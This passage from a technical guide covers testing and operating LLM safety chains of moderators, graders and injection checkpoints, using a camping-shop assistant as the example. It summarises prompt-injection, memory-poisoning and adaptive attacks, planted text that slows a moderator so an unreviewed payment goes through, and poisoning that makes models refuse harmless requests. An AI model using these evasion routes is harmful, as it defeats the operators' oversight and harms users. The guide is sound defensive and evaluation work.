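| GPT-5 | Off | 0 | 0 | 54 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | On | 0 | 32 | 22 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 0 | 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen | Off | 6 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
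| Qwen | On | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama | On | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Without ChannelGuard, no attack succeeded against either GPT-5 or Llama, but Azure's filter accounted for 54 of GPT-5's 90 safe outcomes and none of Llama's. The filter stopped all 30 obvious memory injections and 24 of the hostile tool outputs, but none of the entries with forged roles.

Hossain and colleagues credit the other safe outcomes to the model itself. But in their detailed records for Qwen without ChannelGuard, the verifier flagged an answer in 59 of the 84 cases. The verifier was a Claude model, so much of the protection credited to Qwen may have come from another company's model. The records are not fully reliable, since they also list six of 30 harmless questions as flagged by the verifier, while the paper reports no false alarms for Qwen.

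### Removing one component at a time

Testing a chain with a component removed shows whether the chain depends on that component to stop attacks. Knowing which component stopped an attack is not enough, because the attack might have failed anyway. ChannelGuard blocked all 90 attacks on the Llama chain, but all 90 had also failed without it, so its checkpoints were an unneeded backup for that model and those attacks.

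Hossain and colleagues removed each checkpoint in turn and repeated the direct injections. Without the checkpoint on the user's message, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 73% on Qwen and from 10% to 77% on Llama. Removing any other checkpoint made no difference on those models. These attacks came only through the user's message, so a removal test has to cover every entry point to show whether the other checkpoints are useful.

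It can also miss components that duplicate each other. If two filters stop the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may let those attacks through. Before deleting a component that seems unnecessary, the operator should test the chain that would remain.

### Protection that belongs to the provider

Hossain and colleagues call protection from a model or cloud provider *borrowed safety*. Azure's filter runs inside Microsoft's service, so the shop would lose it by moving its assistant to a model on its own server, even if the shop's own code stayed the same. A provider can also change a filter while the shop is still using it.

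The shop might not notice the loss if it tested only tool and memory attacks, which rarely succeeded on any of the five models. Hossain and colleagues report that direct injection succeeded about a third of the time on GPT-5 behind Azure's filter, and about four-fifths of the time on the two models without a filter.

The filter cannot explain all of that difference. It stopped six of the 30 direct injections on GPT-5, while ten succeeded. Even if all six had succeeded without the filter, the rate would have been 16 out of 30, or 53%, still well below the rates for Qwen and Llama. Measuring the filter's effect properly would require running GPT-5 with and without it. An operator whose provider does not allow this can at least record how often the filter acts.

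A new model can also change how well the operator's own defences work. ChannelGuard's memory checkpoint blocked all 30 attacks on Qwen and Llama in which a memory entry gradually became more like an instruction, but none on GPT-5. ChannelGuard gives a text the same score whichever model runs the chain. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the models wrote different text earlier in the chain, which changed what reached the checkpoint.

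### What 30 attempts can show

Thirty failed attacks don't prove that an attack never works. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that 30 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The operator can therefore say only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most about 9.5%. The same calculation gives the limits for larger tests.

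| Independent attempts, none successful | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Attempts are not independent if they repeat the same attack. In the ChannelGuard study, the 30 hostile tool outputs used only five different injections. If a checkpoint's verdict depends on the injection, not the question, the test is closer to five attempts than to 30. If all five attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

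Small samples also make comparisons uncertain. With GPT-5, direct injection succeeded on ten questions without ChannelGuard and five with it. The checkpoints stopped the attack on six questions where it had worked before, but on one question it succeeded only with the checkpoints on. If they had no effect, each of these seven changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

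2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125

so the apparent improvement could easily be luck. With Qwen, all 23 changes were improvements, which luck can hardly explain.

Repeated tests of GPT-5 with the same settings also gave different results. Three of the study's tables list attack success rates of 17%, 7% and 10% for the full system, or five, two and three successes in 30. Removing a checkpoint raised the rate from 7% to 13%, but that is only two more successes, and results for the unchanged system differed by as many as three.

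### Why standard attacks make a defence look better

Researchers often test defences with published collections of attacks, which makes results easier to compare. However, developers may train or adjust their moderators on the same collections. Most of the attacks target only the chat model and don't try to get past the surrounding filters. A real attacker can observe how a particular chain responds and change the attack.

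*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), a study by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, found that the attack success rate against a chain rose from 0% to 71% on one dataset when the attack was designed for that chain.

ChannelGuard's results show that a defence can do better when it resembles the attacks used to test it. Three phrases on its list contain the marker that the attacks tried to produce, and one of these was the closest match in about half of all blocks on Qwen and Llama. To check whether the checkpoints were only detecting the marker, Hossain and colleagues replaced it with random text. The checkpoints still blocked 90 of 90 attacks on Qwen and 88 of 90 on Llama, so they were mainly reacting to the surrounding wording. That wording was also close to phrases on the list, which may explain why rewording made such a difference.

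Tests of guard models show a similar problem with unfamiliar inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the best model overall, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

Some models' results fell partly because of the choice of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard model that allowed almost everything would do much better on the public set. We can use Young's totals to separate out the harmful prompts. The ranges in the table allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

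| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard caught a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts than of the earlier ones. Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian caught about the same share of both, so most of their lost accuracy came from the different mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard still caught at least as many of the new harmful prompts as Llama Guard did.

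Qwen3Guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training, but Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove this. The new prompts were also less direct, often presenting a request as business or research. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A guard model could reasonably allow that question, so the fall may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

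*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for a detector called protectai-v2. It made no errors on a test that overlapped with public data, but caught nothing in a different set of 200 examples. *GuardNet* interprets this as memorisation. But the second set comes from a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, so the detector may have failed because it was designed to detect a different kind of attack.

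An operator can reduce these problems by writing a private set of attacks and never using it to adjust the defences. Some of these attacks should be in the languages and styles that the chain's users write in. The operator should also ask people who know the design to attack the chain, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. The operator can then use the attacks that succeed to improve the chain, but needs new ones for the next test.

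### Errors by the models that grade the test

Tests can produce thousands of answers, so researchers often use another language model, called a *grader*, to decide which attacks succeeded. The same chain can look safe or unsafe depending on the grader.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models label the same 900 answers as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. The attack success rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on which model graded the answers. Three small models often labelled harmful answers as evasions, especially when the answers presented the information as fiction or history.

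The overall agreement between graders hid this mistake. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78% of the time but never used the compliance label, which Gemini used 128 times. Because most of the answers were refusals, a grader could agree on those and still miss every successful attack. Counting how often each grader uses each label is easy and would reveal the problem.

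The reference grader may have missed successes too. Human volunteers graded samples of the two sets, and their grades imply a success rate of 27% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for the reference grader on the same answers. A larger grader is not necessarily better, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found slightly more successes than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model trained for safety, did not neglect the compliance label. Small graders might perform better if they were trained specifically for safety or asked to reason before answering, but Bin Safi did not test either change.

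Graders can also count failed attacks as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human judgments of 6,642 answers that one grader had flagged as harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other graders were only slightly more accurate than guessing. The selection left out the many obvious refusals, which are easy to grade, so the result applies to difficult cases and not to a typical test. However, the difficult cases largely determine the reported attack success rate.

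Repeated attempts make this kind of error more likely. Many tests count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any of the answers. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 1,000 independent attempts, even if no attack works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, in one comparison, an attack based on many random variations looked the most successful of those tested but had the lowest success rate after correction for false successes.

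Using several graders does not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. It is better to have people check some of the answers the grader flagged and some it did not, because checking only flagged answers finds false successes but not the successes the grader missed.

The grader's instructions also matter. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade 100 answers from the GPT-5 chain. When they were instructed to look for the marker, agreement between the two was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When they were instructed only to rate safety in general, it was 0.06, because GPT-5 rated answers containing the marker as safe. The marker was harmless, so this was a reasonable reading of the instruction, but it did not measure whether the attack had worked.

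The shop can detect refunds without a grader by checking its test payment records, but it needs a grader for false recalls because an assistant can announce a recall in many ways.

### What a security claim should report

A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking everything. In the ChannelGuard study, a filter that looks for unusual text reduced successful attacks on GPT-5 to zero but also blocked all 30 harmless questions. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend reporting false alarms and what stopped each attack alongside the attack success rate. Bin Safi adds eight items about grading, including the exact grading instructions, how many times the grader used each label and whether people checked its grades.

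The table combines these recommendations with the test procedure into a minimum report. The example uses invented figures for the shop's refund system.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | A refund for goods that nobody returned |
| System | Names and versions of all models, the provider, filter settings, instructions and test date |
| Entry points | Reviews, display names and shoppers' messages tested; staff notes not tested |
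| Attacks | 300 different private texts, none used to adjust the system; two testers who knew the design also spent 40 hours attacking it |
| Result and uncertainty | No refunds from the 300 texts, so the true rate for similar attacks could be up to 1.0%; the two testers obtained none either |
| What stopped the attacks | Review moderator 212, assistant ignored the instruction 61, refund program 27 |
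| Removal tests | Without the refund program, 19 attacks obtained a refund; without the provider's filter, none did |
| Effect on honest users | Of 1,000 genuine reviews, the moderator blocked four and gave no usable verdict on three |
| Grading | A program checked the payment records, and a member of staff reviewed 50 of the results |
| Next test | Before any change of model, provider, instructions or filter settings |

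## Running the chain: false alarms, missing verdicts and incidents

Attacks are common in tests but rare in ordinary traffic, so a chain that tests well may still block mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and has three moderators that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests that at least one moderator blocks is

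1 − (1 − 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0297

or 2.97%, which is about 29,700 requests. If the moderators also catch 95 of the attacks, the share of blocks that are correct is

95 / (95 + 29,700) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. Overlapping errors would help a little. If all three moderators objected to the same harmless requests, they would wrongly block only about 10,000, but fewer than one block in 100 would be correct.

Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a software company's guide, suggests keeping the combined false-alarm rate below 2%. To stay within that limit, three independent moderators could each wrongly block at most 0.67% of harmless requests. Together they would turn away up to 20,000 of every million harmless requests. Much lower rates are possible when moderators screen for a narrow subject. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which screen for help with a few kinds of weapon, refused 0.05% of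 real traffic, or about 500 requests in a million.

### Checking blocked requests again

The operator can send each blocked request to a slower, more careful moderator before refusing it, and then send any blocks it upholds to staff. The table continues the example with invented figures. The second moderator upholds 95% of the correct blocks and 2% of the false alarms. Of the blocks that reach them, staff uphold 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the false alarms.

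| Arrangement | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three moderators | 95 | 29,700 | 0.3% | None |
| With a second-stage check | 90 | 594 | 13% | About 29,800 model checks |
| With a second-stage check and staff | 86 | 30 | 74% | The same checks, and 684 staff reviews |

At two minutes per case, staff would need about 23 hours, compared with almost 1,000 without the second-stage check. The second-stage check and staff review also let some attacks through, because each can overturn a correct block. Both take time, so staff review works better for a product review that can wait a few hours than for a chat answer.

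The 2% figure has to be measured on harmless requests that the first three moderators blocked. A second-stage moderator built on the same base model may repeat their mistakes, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would not show this. Staff who see more than 300 harmless requests for every attack may also become less careful, as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests did.

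### False alarms as the attacker's goal

Some attackers want a moderator to block harmless content. A seller might try to silence customers who praise a rival, or someone might want to stop a service altogether. Safin and colleagues' experiment showed that a planted document can be enough to cause such false alarms.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who can add a short text to everything a victim sends. When the attacker had a copy of the moderator, the most successful versions of the attack made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests. Without a copy, the attacker could still get it to block up to 87%, while GPT-4o refused at most 16% under the same conditions. The danger is limited because the attacker must first get into the victim's software or trick the victim into using a hostile template. The two defences tested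 made the moderator almost useless, since it caught less than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

A shared data store gives an attacker an easier way in. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes texts that make a chat model refuse any question for which it retrieves them. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when these texts made up 0.015% to 0.112% of the store, which would be 15 to 112 reviews out of 100,000. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that another early method has become much less effective against the latest models, but proposes a new one that needs only one planted document. Newer models therefore resist only some of these attacks.

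In the camping shop, such a review could make the assistant refuse to answer every question about one stove. The refusals would come from the assistant, so the moderators' records might show nothing unusual. The shop could detect the attack by counting the assistant's refusals for each product.

An attacker can also try to prevent a moderator from reaching a verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that leads a language-model moderator to reason at length before it decides. The planted text made the reasoning 13 to 63 times longer across eight models from several companies and one specialised moderator. More capable models were no more resistant, and a prompt-injection detector rated the text as almost certainly harmless.

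In one experiment, an agent shopped on a website while a moderator checked each action. The attack increased the average check from 1.3 seconds to 35. When the system was set to block any action whose check took longer than 30 seconds, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of its ten tasks, compared with five without the attack. When the system instead allowed such actions, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it submitted a payment that no moderator had reviewed. Ten tasks are too few to compare completion rates reliably, but the unreviewed payment shows that an attacker can get an action allowed without review by delaying the check.

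The delay can also affect people who never encounter the hostile text. When several agents shared one moderator, a single poisoned agent occupied it for more than 12 minutes, and the others waited about two minutes each. The operator can prevent this by limiting the time for each check and giving each customer a separate queue. In the shopping test, the planted text was hidden on the page, so removing invisible text would have stopped that attack, but not one that used visible text.

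### When no verdict arrives

Moderators also fail without an attacker. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), an engineering article on tianpan.co, warns that operators often give moderators only a fraction of the chat model's computing capacity, so the moderators become overloaded first when traffic rises. It recommends running independent checks in parallel, so that users wait only for the slowest, and keeping the moderators switched on during load tests. Some missing verdicts come from the content itself, like the garbled replies in Cloudflare's study.

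Suppliers disagree about what should happen when a check fails to run. Acteon's *LLM Guardrails* and cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describe software that blocks the request by default. TrueFoundry's *Guardrails Overview* and Mend's *Error Handling* describe software that continues by default, as Azure's filter does. An operator who combines such products may therefore have a chain that blocks requests after a failed check at one handoff but lets them through at the next. The operator should set the behaviour at each handoff deliberately and test it by switching the moderator off.

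The choice depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do and how much of it the operator could undo. Let *q* be the probability that a request without a verdict is harmful, *H* the harm that would remain after the operator had reversed what it could, and *D* the cost of holding back a harmless request. The operator should fail open only if

*q* × *H* < (1 − *q*) × *D*

The value of *q* can be much higher than the share of attacks in ordinary traffic. Of the million requests above, 100 are attacks, or one in 10,000. Suppose one in 1,000 harmless requests times out, or about 1,000 in total, and an attacker makes all 100 attacks time out. Then *q* is 100/1,100, or about 9%. If *q* were only one in 10,000, failing open would be reasonable unless *H* were about 10,000 times *D* or more. At 9%, it is reasonable only if *H* is less than ten times *D*.

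Nobody can measure *H* and *D* exactly, but rough estimates are enough to settle three cases in the shop.

| Action without a verdict | Harm that would remain | Cost of holding it back | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer about a product | Usually small, if the assistant has no tools and reads no reviews | The shopper leaves without an answer | Fails open, but only with the assistant restricted in this way |
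| Customer's review | Shoppers may have read it, and the assistant may have repeated it, before staff remove it | The review appears a few hours late | Fails closed and puts the review in a queue |
| Refund | Money that the shop may never recover | The customer waits, and staff can handle urgent cases | Fails closed until a check succeeds |

A chatbot that discusses medicines should fail closed, because one bad answer could cause an irreversible injury. A shop that cannot restrict its assistant during a fault should also fail closed, and could show shoppers the ordinary product page instead.

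Failing closed lets an attacker stop the service, so the shop needs an alarm for missing verdicts as well as a queue. Acteon's software counts every failed check, whether or not the request went through. The shop should record failed checks as "no verdict", never as "allow", so that it can find them later.

### Responding to an incident

Suppose a shopper complains that the assistant wrongly told her that her tent had been recalled. The shop can respond in six steps.

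1. Preserve what each component read and returned, including scores, times, and the versions of models and policies.
2. Find the first wrong decision.
3. Recheck everything the chain has approved since that mistake became possible.
4. Remove hostile text from every store that a component can read.
5. Repair the fault.
6. Test the whole chain again.

Staff should hide the suspect review from the assistant immediately, but keep a copy where no model can retrieve it. If they delete it first, they may lose the only evidence of how it got through. The saved records will contain customers' messages, so the shop should restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

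The developers, rather than a moderator, may have made the first wrong decision. In the earlier trace of the false recall, they chose to send stored reviews to the assistant without a check. Retraining the output filter, which handled the answer last, would not have fixed that. If the records show instead that a hidden message caused the review moderator to approve an advert, the review moderator needs fixing.

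The date of that decision determines how far back to look. If the fault began with a model change 30 days ago and the shop approves 400 reviews a day, it has 12,000 reviews to recheck. A repaired moderator with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about 120 of them, few enough for staff to read before deleting any. The shop should also search its saved conversations for other shoppers who were told about the recall and give them the correct information.

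Copies of a hostile text can remain in search indexes, saved summaries, an agent's memory and backups. Zhou and colleagues point out that a poisoned file in a code repository affects every later session that reads it, including other developers' sessions. The shop should therefore rebuild its search index after deleting the review, and delete the review again if it restores an old backup.

The new test should include the original attack, reworded versions of it, and ordinary reviews that resemble it. A fix that blocks every review containing the word "recall" would stop the attack, but it would also block customers' reviews that mention a real recall.

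A sudden rise in refusals is also a reason to investigate, even if nothing harmful got through. When many requests fail, Zhang and colleagues advise manually checking everything between the user and the model, because hostile text may have entered a template that nobody normally reads.

### Turning failures into rules

Lattice, the system that Broadhurst and colleagues compared with Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails, uses a language model to write and edit a moderator's rules. It starts with 100 labelled conversations and simulates similar ones to see which rules they trigger. If the rules miss a harmful conversation, Lattice broadens the closest rule or writes a new one. If they raise a false alarm, it narrows the rule responsible. It also deletes rules that are never triggered, merges similar ones, and restores the best earlier set if the F1 score falls.

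In the published test, this process reduced 23 initial rules to six and cost about $20. In a separate test, the final rules caught 93% of harmful conversations, and 90% of their flags were correct. Half of the conversations in that test were harmful, so these results imply that the rules also flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. Broadhurst and colleagues mention that Lattice could be used with a customer-service chatbot that has 100,000 conversations a day. If nearly all of those conversations are harmless, Lattice would wrongly flag about 10,000 a day at that rate.

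After deployment, Lattice looks for conversations that a general safety check flags but its own rules do not. Another model writes variations of these conversations to find more gaps, and Lattice edits the rules accordingly. In a trial on 100 conversations about ethical questions, it found eight gaps, made 24 test cases and changed the rules five times. The F1 score rose from 86% to 93%.

The improvement may be smaller on new conversations, because the published algorithm scores the edited rules on the same conversations in which it found the gaps. In live use, the process cannot find an attack that the general check also misses. It also cannot calculate F1 without correctly labelled conversations, so an operator who wants the safeguard against bad edits still needs people to label a test set.

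Learning from live traffic also lets outsiders influence the rules. Suppose a rival seller's friends report dozens of honest reviews of the shop's best tent as spam. If the system accepts the reports as labels, it may write a rule that blocks praise for that tent. A general test set may contain only one or two reviews of the tent, so the overall F1 score might hardly change and Lattice would keep the rule.

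Broadhurst and colleagues did not test Lattice against deliberately misleading input, but Zhang and colleagues ran a related experiment, retraining chat models on examples of harmless requests followed by refusals. After retraining on ten examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2%. Retraining a model is different from editing written rules, so these rates do not apply directly to Lattice, but they show that a few bad examples can sometimes have a large effect.

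The shop can use reports to choose which reviews staff should check, and let the system learn only from the staff's decisions. It should store each new rule with the cases that led to it, so that staff can withdraw the rule if those cases prove false. A new rule can also run for a week without blocking anything, so that staff can see whether it would mainly affect one product or one group of customers.

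### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

Users can challenge a wrong block only if they know about it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives them the right to be told why a service restricted their content and to appeal, wherever the provider is based. The text published by the Council of the European Union sets separate duties for hosting services, which store what users provide, and online platforms, which also make it available to the public.

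A hosting service must give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes their content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. It must do the same when it suspends an account or payments. The user must receive the statement by the time the restriction starts. The statement must explain the facts behind the decision, the applicable law or contract term, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. The duty does not apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive high-volume advertising. A service that uses automated tools to handle reports of illegal content must also tell the people who made the reports that it uses them.

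An online platform must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months. Automated tools may help with these complaints, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Users can then take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision is not binding. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. Small companies are exempt from these platform duties unless their platform is very large. They must still give reasons for their decisions. Larger providers must also publish indicators of their automated moderators' accuracy and possible error rate.

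The law firm RPC reports in *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) that companies risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue if they don't meet the DSA's requirements.

Users who appeal often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent analysis of very large platforms, found a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025. The rate varied widely between services, with YouTube reversing 9.6% of appealed decisions and the retailer SHEIN 93.5%. These figures don't measure how often automated moderators are wrong, because they include decisions by people and because users are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong.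 An operator can better estimate how many blocks are wrong by having staff check a random sample of all blocks.

Results from independent bodies are even harder to interpret. The Commission reports that they overturned 52% of decisions in closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, while the independent analysis puts the rate for very large platforms at 85.5% in the second half. Some of these reversals may be default decisions. According to its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, often decides for the user because the platform has not supplied the content. Courthouse News reports that the centre received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026.

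Platforms appear to do less about false reports than about unfounded complaints. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in half a year, nearly all on YouTube, but only 438 for clearly unfounded reports. A platform whose moderators learn from reports therefore cannot assume that the threat of suspension will deter false reports.

The camping shop stores its customers' reviews, so it probably has to give reasons when it blocks one. It is less certain whether the shop must also handle complaints. Only online platforms have that duty, and the Act does not treat a service as an online platform if publishing users' content is only a minor, inseparable feature of another service.

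The shop can meet its duty to explain a block and still follow the earlier advice to make all refusals look the same. It can tell the customer that an automated check blocked her review, quote the line and the rule against advertising, and explain how to reach a member of staff. The Act's list of required information does not include the moderator's name or score, so the shop can keep those in its own records.
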